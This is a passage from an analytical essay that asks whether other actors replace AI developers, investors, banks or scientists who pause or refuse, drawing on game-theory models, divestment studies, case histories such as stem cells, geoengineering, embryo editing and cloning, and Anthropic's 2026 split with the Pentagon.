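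A country that is ahead may also pause while the other carries on. This happens if its lead is large enough to win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, and a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have come to fear a catastrophe more, which would help a moratorium. But much of their evidence consists of open letters, opinion polls and summits from 2023 and 2024, which show growing concern but not whether any government has passed these thresholds.

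### Why the models disagree

| Model | Can rivals react during the race? | What creates the danger? | What do they do if one developer holds back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan | No | Every lab's research | Slow down somewhat after a drastic cut, but may speed up after a small one |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | No | Too little spending on safety | Slow down if the commitment is credible |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Yes, but stopping is permanent | The leader's development | Stop too, if they see it in time and both firms trust each other enough |
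| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Yes, and they can restart | The leader's distance ahead of safety research | Follow or race on, depending on the danger and what they expect |
| Roussel and colleagues | No | A win by a country that raced | Pause or race, depending on the gap and the cost of catastrophe |

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more about rivals raises the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh usually find that it helps. The findings differ because the models give competitors different information. In Armstrong's model, teams learn how able their rivals are and then choose their level of care once, so they can use the information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival has slowed down and can respond. Inspections that confirmed a pause without revealing how close each company was to a breakthrough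 would avoid some of the harm in Armstrong's model.

It is harder to say whose progress creates the danger. If every lab's research adds to it, as in Gan's model, any lab that slows down reduces the risk a little, even if nobody follows. If only the leader's progress matters, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lab that is behind doesn't directly reduce the risk by slowing down, and a leader that stops removes the danger only until another lab overtakes it. Losing control of an AI system could happen at any lab with a sufficiently capable model, which fits Gan's model better. But a lab two years behind is probably much less dangerous than the leader, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's.

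All the developers in these models also agree on how dangerous the technology is. Two companies that interpret the same evidence differently could fall in different rows of Fudenberg and Koh's table, with one willing to keep pace and the other determined to race. Research that measured the danger more convincingly might settle that disagreement, but inspecting computing power would not.

Finally, Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two developers, and that number stays fixed once the race has begun. Their argument for stopping also works with more firms if information is instant and perfect, because each firm that stops can expect the next to follow. The argument is much weaker if one firm doesn't believe in the danger or can hide its work. If the leading American AI companies all stopped and their Chinese rivals kept up their present pace, the most advanced AI would start improving again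 within about a year.

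## Do other investors step in when some refuse?

In the supply-and-demand illustration, other investors replaced 90 percent of the withdrawn money, but that figure depended on a guess about how strongly they respond to a better return. Since then, economists have studied what happened when investors and banks refused to fund polluters, gun sellers and coal companies. In their results, the share of withdrawn money that others replaced ranges from almost all to very little.

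### How selling a share could stop a project

Suppose Dogwood is listed on a stock exchange, and a church pension fund sells its stake in protest at the liver pill. Dogwood loses no money, because it received its money when it first issued the shares, and the sale only changes who owns them. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) describes two ways the sale could still affect the company. One is that the new owner might push Dogwood to behave differently, but someone willing to buy the stake probably cares less about the harm than the church did.

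The other way is through the price. If many investors sell, the price has to fall before others will buy. Dogwood must then give up a larger part of its future profits for every dollar it raises, so its cost of capital goes up. Suppose it is considering a $100 million laboratory that would earn $10.5 million a year indefinitely. At a cost of capital of 10 percent, those earnings are worth $105 million today, so Dogwood builds the laboratory. At 11 percent, they are worth about $95 million, which is less than the laboratory costs, so Dogwood doesn't build it.

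Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, explain why polluters' shares fall in price when green investors avoid them. The remaining investors have to hold all the polluters' shares, so each carries more of the same risk and wants a discount for it. A polluter can escape the discount by reforming, which is worthwhile if its shares gain more value than the reform costs. Heinkel and colleagues estimated that green investors would need to make up more than 20 percent of the market before any polluter reformed. At the time, they made up at most 10 percent.

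Berk and van Binsbergen show that three numbers largely determine the rise in the cost of capital: the fraction of investors' money that refuses, the fraction of the market it refuses to hold, and how closely the rejected shares move with the rest. In a simplified version, where all shares are equally volatile and all investors equally cautious, the rise is about

m × t × (1 − ρ²) × q/(1 − q)

Here m is the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets, t is the rejected part of the market, ρ is the correlation between rejected and other shares, and q is the fraction of money that refuses. The last term grows as fewer investors are left to hold the rejected shares. The term in ρ is small if other shares are good substitutes, because investors then need little extra return to swap a clean portfolio for a dirty one.

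The next table assumes that m is 6 percent, t is a quarter and ρ is 0.93.

| Money that refuses | Rise in the cost of capital, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.004 |
| 10% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.81 |

Berk and van Binsbergen's own estimate is almost the same as the one in the first row. Socially conscious investors hold less than 2 percent of American stock-market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies, which raises those companies' cost of capital by 0.0044 percentage points. The laboratory's earnings would then be worth $104.95 million instead of $105 million. More than 80 percent of the market would have to refuse for the effect to be large. Heinkel and colleagues' figure of 20 percent is much lower because it is the share at which the first polluter reforms, and a polluter that can reform cheaply will do so after only a small rise in its cost of capital.

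The formula also suggests that a campaign against a single company or a small industry has even less effect, because other investors have only a few extra shares to buy. The exception is a company or industry whose shares behave very differently from the rest of the market.

Berk and van Binsbergen tested their estimate on the index that the largest social index fund follows. When a company joined or left the index because its social or environmental rating changed, its share price hardly moved. Hartzmark and Shue (2023), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, cite a study that seems to contradict this. The study inferred from managers' comments on calls with investors that polluting companies believed their cost of capital rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to clean ones between 2016 and 2021, almost 600 times Berk and van Binsbergen's figure. But investors may also have wanted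 higher returns from polluters because they expected stricter climate laws, and that would have raised polluters' cost of capital even without a boycott.

### What happened when banks refused

A bank that stops lending withholds new money from a company, while a shareholder who sells existing shares does not. Banks also learn things about their borrowers that other banks don't know, so a borrower may find it hard to switch. Both are reasons to expect that a bank that stops lending is replaced less often than a shareholder who sells.

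In 2013, the US Department of Justice began pressing banks to drop customers in some legal but controversial industries, such as firearms, tobacco, pornography and online gambling. It called this Operation Choke Point and ended it in 2017. Sachdeva, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Defunding Controversial Industries*, followed 5,670 firms in these industries using confidential Federal Reserve records of loans above $1 million. They identified eleven large banks that the department had targeted at different times, and compared their lending with that of banks it had not targeted. The two groups had looked similar beforehand, so later differences probably came from the operation.

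The targeted banks cut the credit they offered these firms by 4.6 percent on average, and by 9.5 percent for firms with less than $250 million in assets. They also ended relationships more often. But the firms became much more likely to start borrowing from banks outside the operation, and their total credit, interest rates, profits and investment didn't measurably change. Smaller firms had to accept shorter loans and pledge more collateral, and small firms already deep in debt did lose some credit.

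This looks like a replacement share close to 1, but the other banks had little lending to replace. Even if the eleven banks had provided half of these firms' credit, the other banks could have filled the gap by lending about 5 percent more. The study also leaves out financial companies, including the payday lenders that were among the operation's main targets.

Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, found that 82 banks published policies between 2014 and 2021 to limit their financing of coal. These banks had previously provided about 60 percent of the coal industry's debt. Some of the policies ruled out little. On Green and Vallee's scale from 0 to 1, the Japanese bank MUFG scored 0.14 because it ruled out only new coal power plants and mines that remove mountaintops. Barclays, which is also phasing out general lending to companies that depend on coal,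 scored 0.93.

Green and Vallee compared coal companies of similar size in the same country, using records of which banks each company had borrowed from between 2009 and 2013, before the policies existed. Companies whose banks later adopted strict policies borrowed less than companies whose banks didn't. Yearly borrowing fell by 20 percent for each standard deviation of extra exposure (roughly how far a typical company is from the average). These companies did not make up the difference by finding new banks or issuing more shares, though some of their existing lenders may have taken a larger part of each loan.

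The policies also affected what the companies did. After 2015, a coal power plant was 41 percent more likely to close in a given year if its owner had one standard deviation more exposure to the policies. The published version of the study estimates that bank exit policies have cut emissions by 0.62 gigatons, about as much as 12 million petrol cars emit over their lifetimes.

### Why coal companies couldn't simply switch banks

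| | Operation Choke Point | Coal |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that pulled back | 11 | 82 |
| Size of the withdrawal | 4.6% of the targeted banks' credit to these firms | Varied by bank, but the banks had provided 60% of the industry's debt |
| Median borrower | $3.9 million of bank credit | $1.2 billion of debt |
| Replacement by other lenders | Almost complete | Little sign of any |
| Effect on the business | None measurable | More plant closures |

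The number of banks that left together probably matters most. If banks with 60 percent of coal lending stopped completely, the rest would have to lend two and a half times as much to fill the gap. Many would have to take on far more debt from one industry than they want. Loan size matters too. Plenty of banks can lend a tobacco wholesaler $4 million, but far fewer can help finance a power plant that will take decades to pay for itself. An article from the University of Rochester, where one of the Choke Point researchers works, reports their view that such restrictions need to be broad and coordinated to succeed.

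CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Challenge of Credit Substitution* (2026), by the legal scholar Alperen Gözlügöl, suggests another explanation. Coal's prospects were worsening for every lender, so few wanted the business that others gave up. In an industry with strong demand, Gözlügöl expects other lenders to step in, and most of the research he reviews finds that they do.

Coal's decline can't easily explain Green and Vallee's main result, because it should have hurt companies in the same country whether or not their banks had strict policies. They also found that the same company, in the same year, borrowed less from its strict banks than from its lax ones. But the decline could well explain why no other lenders replaced the strict banks. If so, banks that stopped lending to a booming industry would achieve much less.

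Gözlügöl also doubts that switching banks is as hard as it looks. A borrower dropped on its own looks suspicious to other banks, but not if its bank has left the whole industry for reasons that are public. After Australia's banks stopped financing coal, for example, Japanese and Chinese lenders took over. Yet there may be fewer lenders willing to step in as more of them leave. In 2020, the finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian producer, described its banking relationships as strong, but by 2023 he was saying that coal producers found it increasingly difficult to attract outside funding.

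Research on fossil fuels more broadly fits Gözlügöl's view better. *Fossil fuel lending has shown no systematic decline over the last decade* describes how Deutsche Bank and UBS dropped out of loans they used to share with Citi, and how Japanese banks such as Mizuho replaced them. Zhang finds signs that lending to polluters is moving abroad and to less regulated lenders.

Sometimes other investors have no gap to fill because the banks kept lending. *Industrial Composition of Syndicated Loans and Banks' Climate Commitments* (Hale, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2024) found that banks had on average shifted their shared loans away from high-emission industries, but the shift was not clearly larger among banks that had signed climate commitments. Counting pledges would therefore overstate how much money had been withdrawn.

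Green and Vallee compared companies, so even their coal results don't show how much less coal the world burned. If a company with lax banks sold the coal that a company with strict banks no longer mined, the second company's lost production would count as an effect of the policies even though the total hadn't changed. Green and Vallee note that world coal production was still growing. It might have grown faster without the policies, but the replacement share for coal could be much higher than for coal loans.

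### Does dearer money make polluters cleaner?

A higher cost of capital can also change how a company operates. Hartzmark and Shue argue that it makes polluters dirtier, because cleaner equipment costs money now and pays off later. Suppose a cement maker can keep an old kiln that earns $10 million a year indefinitely, or build a cleaner one that earns $5 million next year and 5 percent more each year after that. At a cost of capital of 10 percent, both kilns are worth $100 million. At 11 percent, the old kiln is worth $91 million and the cleaner one $83 million.

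Hartzmark and Shue found this pattern in company data from 2002 to 2020. In the fifth of companies with the highest emissions per dollar of revenue, emissions rose by 6.3 tons per $1 million of revenue when a company's estimated cost of capital rose by one percentage point. Companies in serious financial trouble added 25 to 50 tons. Clean companies' emissions hardly changed, because companies such as insurers have few ways to pollute, even when capital is expensive.

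The rise of 6.3 tons is small, though. By Hartzmark and Shue's figures, the average company in the dirtiest fifth emits roughly 1,300 tons per $1 million of revenue, so the rise is about 0.5 percent. If more expensive capital also shrinks the company by more than that, its total emissions fall. Hartzmark and Shue accept that a large enough increase in the cost of capital would put polluters out of business, but they focus on emissions per dollar because the world still needs cement and food.

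Their result is therefore compatible with Green and Vallee's finding of lower total emissions and more closures. A financial squeeze that closes some producers and makes the rest a little dirtier can satisfy someone who wants less of a technology, but it is more worrying for someone who wants the same technology made more carefully. If Dogwood runs short of money, it may cancel a long safety study well before it gives up on the pill.

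Investors could instead reward polluters for improving. But Hartzmark and Shue find, in the 2026 version of their paper, that sustainable investors pay too much attention to percentage cuts in emissions. This rewards clean companies for trivial improvements, while polluters gain little from making much larger absolute cuts.

### Selling shares or voting them

A shareholder who objects to what a company does can sell their shares or keep them and vote. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares these options in a model where some people care, at least slightly, about how their decisions affect others.

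Suppose a factory causes $150 million of harm and could prevent it for $100 million. A shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would lose $100 if it cleaned up, while society would gain a net $50 million. If she values a dollar for other people as much as a thousandth of a cent for herself, that gain is worth $500 to her, so she votes for the clean-up. If most shareholders care at least this much, the clean-up passes.

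Selling is a bigger sacrifice for a shareholder than voting, because she gives up an investment she would otherwise keep. Selfish investors also undo part of the effect by buying more once the price drops, so only people who care a lot will sell. In the model, nobody sells if even the most caring investors wouldn't pay most of the clean-up cost themselves. Selling works better than voting only if most shareholders are completely selfish, because they would vote the proposal down.

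In the model, shareholders have a binding vote on the right question. Real shareholders often don't, and founders sometimes hold special shares that let them outvote everyone else. Berk and van Binsbergen also favour buying shares and using the votes. They add that investors can make a difference by funding worthwhile projects that would lose money, since nobody else would pay for them. Refusing to fund a profitable project has much less effect, because plenty of other investors want it.

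A vote at one company still binds only that company. But big funds tend to own shares in many competing companies, and Broccardo and colleagues show that their result still holds when shareholders vote on all their companies together. The same investors could in principle impose the same limit on Alder, Birch and Cedar. That would come close to a common rule, but it wouldn't bind private companies or firms with other owners.

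### Anthropic and money from the Gulf

In 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake in the AI company Anthropic, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. The largest buyer was a company owned by Mubadala, a state fund in neighbouring Abu Dhabi. Anthropic lost no money by turning the Saudis away, because the proceeds went to FTX.

Anthropic found it harder to be selective when raising new money. In July 2025, the magazine WIRED published parts of a memo in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He disliked the idea of enriching authoritarian rulers, but rivals were already taking money from the region, and Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without it. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a $13 billion funding round that September. In February 2026,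 MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, helped lead a $30 billion round.

Anthropic's rivals had also raised money from the Gulf. MGX had invested in OpenAI and in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, by the end of 2024, and the Saudi state-owned company Humain put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026. The total from the Gulf is hard to work out, because the companies usually announce the size of a round without saying how much each investor paid.

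Anthropic's change of mind is some evidence that investors are not fully interchangeable when a company needs tens of billions of dollars. If it could have raised the same amount elsewhere on the same terms, it would have had little reason to drop a principle and annoy its staff. It might still have found the money on somewhat worse terms, and nobody outside the company knows how much worse. The episode also shows how competition discourages a company from restricting its own funding. If Anthropic had refused the Gulf funds' money, it would have lost that funding, while the funds could have invested in its rivals instead.

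Nobody seems to have measured whether a campaign to keep investors out of AI has worked. Total investment has grown so fast that even a sizeable effect would be hard to see in it. A better test would copy Green and Vallee by comparing AI companies whose existing backers had come under pressure with similar companies whose backers had not. Until somebody does that, Gözlügöl's argument about demand is a reason to expect other investors to fill most of the gap. Lenders had cause to doubt coal's future, whereas investors in AI are betting on enormous growth.

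### How many other backers are there?

None of these studies follows start-ups, but some suggest that small companies are less able to replace lost funding. Bank exits hit small coal companies harder than large ones, and the only Choke Point firms that lost credit overall were small and heavily indebted. A review cited by Broccardo and colleagues found that divestment has little or no lasting effect on the prices of listed shares, but can affect the value and cost of capital of other kinds of investment.

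A calculation shows why the number of possible backers matters. Suppose each investor who considers a new venture has a 10 percent chance of funding it, and the venture needs only one backer. The table shows what happens if half the investors refuse on principle.

| Possible backers | Chance of funding | Chance if half refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 99% |
| 20 | 88% | 65% |
| 4 | 34% | 19% |

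The boycott hardly matters when a venture has a hundred possible backers, but it nearly halves the venture's chances when there are only four. Real investors copy one another, so a respected specialist's refusal could do more damage than this, and a respected specialist's endorsement could do more good. Strange ideas that only a few specialists understand are therefore the easiest to stop by refusing money. But a large market prize attracts more people willing to take a chance on a strange idea, and if one start-up never gets funded, a dozen of its competitors may.

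A large listed company is at the other extreme. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy its shares, and Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that a boycott would have to include most of the market to affect the company noticeably. The biggest private AI companies are just as large, but only a limited number of funds can put billions into a single private company, so a joint refusal by several of them could hurt. Anthropic's planned stock-market listing would weaken that pressure by opening the company to millions of other investors.

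## Do others take over research that is restricted or abandoned?

Scientists are much less interchangeable than investors' dollars, so a field might slow down a lot when it loses a brilliant scientist. Few leading scientists abandon a field in mid-career, but some die, and their deaths are a good test of this because the causes are usually unrelated to the field's prospects.

### When a leading scientist dies

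Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied 452 eminent biomedical scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They used software to find the articles closest in subject to each scientist's recent papers, and treated each cluster as a small field. They then compared 3,076 fields whose eminent scientist had died with 31,142 similar fields whose eminent scientist was still alive.

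After a star researcher died, the star's co-authors published 20.7 percent fewer articles in the field than they otherwise would have, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. The co-authors had produced about 11 percent of the articles, so a field with 100 articles a year would lose about two and gain nearly eight. The outsiders arrived gradually, and by the fifth year their extra articles fully offset the co-authors' missing ones. Research grants followed much the same pattern.

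This looks like a replacement share above 1, but the counts leave out the star's own papers. Including them would lower the share, possibly to below 1.

The newcomers worked on central topics in the field but drew on ideas from elsewhere instead of continuing the star's work. All the growth came from articles that cited nothing in the field's existing literature. The number of their articles that reached the top 1 percent by citations rose by about 38 percent, while the number in the bottom half hardly changed. This outcome might satisfy someone who wanted to end a particular line of research, but not someone who wanted to slow the whole field.

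Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they didn't want to challenge a living star. The researchers found little sign that stars had used their influence over grants or journals to keep rivals out. Fewer outsiders entered the field when the star's collaborators were a close-knit group or helped decide who got funding. Firms that have given up on catching up with a dominant company may likewise try again when it leaves.

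The fields in this study are tiny, with about 76 articles each at the time of the star's death, and a biologist can enter one by choosing a different next project. This may be why the results seem to conflict with the earlier estimate that others replace only about 12 percent of researchers who leave a field. The newcomers' old fields probably lost some of what the star's field gained.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to sciences with very small teams, such as pure mathematics, or very large ones, such as particle physics. Unlike a scientist who dies, a company that closes may not leave behind published papers that anyone can build on.

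### Would somebody else have made the discovery?

Another argument that researchers are replaceable is that several people have sometimes made the same discovery independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1922, the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 such cases. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", even those that seem to have a single discoverer.

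Lemley (2011), a patent lawyer, similarly concludes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams produced almost every significant new technology at about the same time. For example, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent documents for the telephone on the same day, and one history of the steamboat lists eight inventors. If he is right, stopping one team delays a technology only until the next team finishes.

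Howells and Katznelson, in IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), argue that Lemley gets the facts wrong about Edison, the Wright brothers, James Watt and others. But even if his account of every case were accurate, these cases would be weak evidence that others would do the work if one developer stopped.

Merton (1963) points out in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed. Suppose ten teams each have a 20 percent chance of solving a problem within five years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89 percent, and losing one team lowers it only to 87 percent. If a funder decides that ten teams are wasteful and pays for two, the chance is 36 percent, and losing one of them lowers it to 20 percent. A problem in either situation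 might later appear on a list of multiple discoveries, but losing a team matters much more when there are only two.

The lists also leave out discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that count both kinds. A 1966 survey of academics suggests that someone else reaches the result first on about 2.5 percent of projects. In structural biology, where researchers register protein structures before publishing them, more than one team worked on about 2.9 percent of proteins between 1999 and 2017. If the chance of someone else publishing an idea stays at 2 to 3 percent a year, an abandoned idea has a 54 to 67 percent chance of going unpublished for 20 years.

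Most ideas are minor, though, and Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, which fits the claim that a large prize attracts substitutes. But able people can still miss something for a long time. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years, then learned after the Cold War that Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on problems of that kind.

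In *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), Li, Lin and Wu analyse more than 40 million articles and reach a conclusion closer to Merton's. They count two papers as the same discovery if both independently replace the same older work in later citations. By that standard, two very different liver pills could count as one discovery if both made the same older treatment obsolete. This suits the question of whether patients will get a pill, but campaigners who object to a particular molecule need a narrower count like Clancy's, which makes replacement look much less certain.

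### Stem cells after 2001

Human embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body, so scientists hoped to use them to repair damaged organs. Obtaining them required destroying a human embryo a few days old. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still create and study new lines, but only with non-federal money.

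Using other money was difficult. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* reports that researchers had to raise private funds and set up a separate laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute said he was limiting his work in the field because it took resources away from other things.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated that American scientists published 35 to 40 percent less embryonic stem cell research than expected, according to ITIF (2012), a technology think tank. The shortfall was largest between 2001 and 2003 and had begun to narrow well before President Obama lifted the restriction in 2009. Furman and colleagues attribute the recovery to elite American institutions and to American researchers who worked with foreign partners.

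ITIF cites the study to argue that private money doesn't make up for federal cuts. That is fair for the first two years, but less so after 2003. In 2004, for example, a Harvard team released 17 new cell lines that it had created without federal money. The same year, California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research over about ten years. Lawsuits held up most of that money until 2007, so it can't explain why the recovery began when it did.

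The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argues that the restriction increased funding worldwide because it spurred state governments, companies and philanthropists to act. It may have done so eventually, since California is unlikely to have voted for $3 billion if the federal government had funded the research freely. But the money arrived six years late and could not make up for the lost time.

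The 35 to 40 percent figure also covers only the United States. Britain, Singapore and other countries supported the research, and any work that moved there would make the worldwide loss smaller. But universities without wealthy donors or foreign partners may have recovered much less than the United States as a whole.

Researchers also developed a substitute that required no embryos. In 2006, Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells that behave much like embryonic stem cells, and a year later it did the same with human cells. Nobody knows whether the American restriction hastened this work, but the objection to destroying embryos made an alternative more attractive.

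### A cancelled experiment and a $75 million company

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with tiny particles high in the atmosphere. A Harvard team wanted to release a small amount of material from a balloon and measure how it behaved. The first flight, over northern Sweden, would only have tested the equipment, but the team called it off in 2021 after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region. Harvard formally abandoned the project in March 2024, although 24tv.ua's *Компанія Stardust винайшла нову частинку для затемнення Сонця* dates its end to 2021.

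In March 2023, three Israeli physicists founded Stardust Solutions to develop reflective particles and the equipment to spread and monitor them. According to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026), the company has raised $75 million, $60 million of it in a round led by the venture capital firm Lowercarbon Capital. Infostart's *Klímavédelem* (2026) includes an October 2025 post announcing that round as the largest yet for a company in this field. Stardust hopes to sell to governments.

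It is unclear whether private investors took over the work Harvard had to give up. Stardust began two years after Harvard's balloon flight was cancelled, but its founders didn't come from the Harvard team, and they started the company while Harvard's project still formally existed. Rising temperatures might have persuaded the same investors to back Stardust even if the balloon had flown.

Stardust also hasn't run an outdoor experiment like the one Harvard planned. Infobae's *Geoingeniería solar* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, promised no outdoor tests until there are specific rules for them. Its early work is confined to laboratories and computer models. As of April 2026, it had not disclosed what its particles are made of, though Yedvab said it would within months. If Stardust did replace Harvard, it replaced a public experiment with secret laboratory work. The protesters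 might see this as a partial success, or as worse than the experiment they stopped.

In 2022, a much smaller company, Make Sunsets, released a few grams of sulphur dioxide from a balloon in Mexico without permission. This was too little to affect the climate, but Mexico responded by banning such experiments. The company carried on in the United States, where it sells "cooling credits" to pay for its balloons. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reports that it has 13 months of cash left. Investors seem much more willing to fund a company that waits for government contracts than one that launches balloons without them.

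### Editing embryos

In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created the first gene-edited babies. He spent three years in prison, and many scientists called for a worldwide moratorium. An edit to an embryo affects nearly every cell of the resulting person, who can pass it on to their children, so a mistake could last for generations.

By 2025, at least three American start-ups were interested in the technology. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu* reports that Preventive has raised $30 million, with backing from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Preventive has reportedly considered working in the United Arab Emirates, where the rules may be looser.

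Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, soon started another company, Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes Origin's New York laboratory, which stores embryos donated by couples with inherited diseases in their families. Origin's scientists extract stem cells from the embryos to test which editing tools might correct a mutation safely. Closing a company does little to stop research if its founder still wants to do the work and can find somewhere to do it.

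None of these companies has said it has started a pregnancy with an edited embryo, which is illegal in the United States. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, says the company is doing only preclinical research and will publish its results before considering clinical trials. The scientific consensus was mainly against starting pregnancies, and an international summit in 2015 supported continued laboratory research. The start-ups therefore haven't yet done what other scientists refused to do.

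Three children were born from He Jiankui's experiment, and nobody has announced another such birth in the more than seven years since. But $30 million of laboratory work could make another more likely, either by making the technique safer or by giving investors a reason to lobby for a change in the law.

### Two gaps that stayed open

Scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Many people expected a cloned human to follow. In 2002, a company named Clonaid said that it had produced one, but it never provided evidence. The company was linked to a religious movement that believes aliens created life on Earth. Almost 30 years after Dolly, there is no credible case of a cloned baby.

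Many countries have banned human reproductive cloning, although the United States has no federal law specifically against it. Early cloning also failed more often than most parents would accept. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, which suggests that biology alone may not prevent human cloning. But demand is probably small, because most people who want a child don't need a genetic copy of anyone, and infertile couples have better options.

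The drugs that American states use for executions are an unusual case, because the companies that refused to supply them could easily have done so. Hospira, the only American maker of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, stopped producing it in 2011. The Danish company Lundbeck then blocked sales of a substitute, pentobarbital, to prisons, and the European Union restricted exports of drugs for use in executions. Pfizer followed with tighter controls in 2016.

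Prisons buy very little of the drugs they use in executions, so a manufacturer gains almost nothing by selling to them and risks its reputation with hospitals and investors. Such sales can also endanger a much larger business. In 2013, Missouri dropped a plan to use the anaesthetic propofol after it became clear that Europe might restrict exports, which would have left American hospitals short.

How long the gap lasted depended on the state. Texas hardly paused, because it found pharmacies willing to mix pentobarbital to order. South Carolina carried out no executions between 2011 and 2024. It obtained the drug only after passing a law in 2023 that kept suppliers' names secret, which suggests that stigma had been a large obstacle. Alabama began using nitrogen gas instead of drugs in 2024. Executions across the country fell from 46 in 2010 to 20 in 2016, but courts and juries had also become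 more reluctant, so the shortage explains only some of that fall. In 2025, states executed more than 40 people, the most in over a decade.

### Comparing the cases

The ratings in this table are rough judgements, especially those for stigma and for the size of markets that don't exist yet.

| Work that stopped | Size of prize | Able substitutes | Legal reach | Stigma | What others did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
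| A dead star's research | Prestige and grants | Many | None | None | Filled the gap in about five years, in new directions |
| US work on new stem cell lines | Large but distant | Many | Federal money only | Moderate | Narrowed the gap after about two years |
| Harvard's geoengineering experiment | Uncertain, with governments as the main buyers | Few | Patchy | High | Funded laboratory work, but very little outdoors |
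| Pregnancies with edited embryos | Potentially large | Few | Bans in many countries | High | Funded laboratory work, but no known births since He's experiment |
| Human cloning | Probably small | Few | Bans in many countries | Very high | Nothing credible in almost 30 years |
| Execution drugs from manufacturers | Tiny | Many able, few willing | European export limits, but legal in the US | High | Pharmacies and other methods filled some of the gap, after up to 13 years |

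Others took over abandoned research most fully in fields with many able people who were held back only by a lack of money or a reluctance to challenge a star scientist. The gaps lasted longest where the work was disreputable and the prize was small. Frontier AI offers a much larger prize than cloning or execution drugs and carries far less stigma, so those two cases are a poor guide to what would happen if one AI company held back.

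Six cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, because several of them tend to occur together. Human cloning has a small market, legal bans and a terrible reputation, and any one of these might have been enough to keep others from taking it up. The list also probably makes replacement look more common than it is, because it consists of well-known cases, and a project that a university quietly drops and nobody picks up doesn't make the news. The embryo-editing and geoengineering companies are only a few years old, so their rows could change a lot by 2030.

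The cases can still disprove the claim that somebody else will always do it, and human cloning is the clearest counterexample. Companies will clone a customer's dog for about $50,000, so some people know how to clone mammals and some customers are willing to pay. Cloning a human would be harder and much riskier, but in almost 30 years no serious company has even offered to try.

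## What happened when one AI developer or building site was stopped?

In February 2026, the American government cut Anthropic off from military work, and in June it forced the company to take its two strongest models off the market for 19 days. In September, OpenAI withheld one of its models. These cases are more relevant to the question than cloning or coal loans because they involve frontier AI.

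### The Pentagon drops Anthropic

The American military had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and Anthropic was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that such surveillance violates fundamental rights and that current models aren't reliable enough to run weapons without people.

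Talks broke down on 27 February. Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label no American company had publicly been given before, and gave the military six months to stop using Anthropic's products. *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced its own deal for classified systems a few hours later.

OpenAI can't have prepared its offer in a few hours. It says it had worked on its safeguards for some time and stayed out of classified work until it thought they were ready. Elon Musk's xAI also had a deal to run its Grok model on classified systems, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). The Pentagon could replace Anthropic on paper within a day because capable substitutes were already available.

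### Did OpenAI accept what Anthropic refused?

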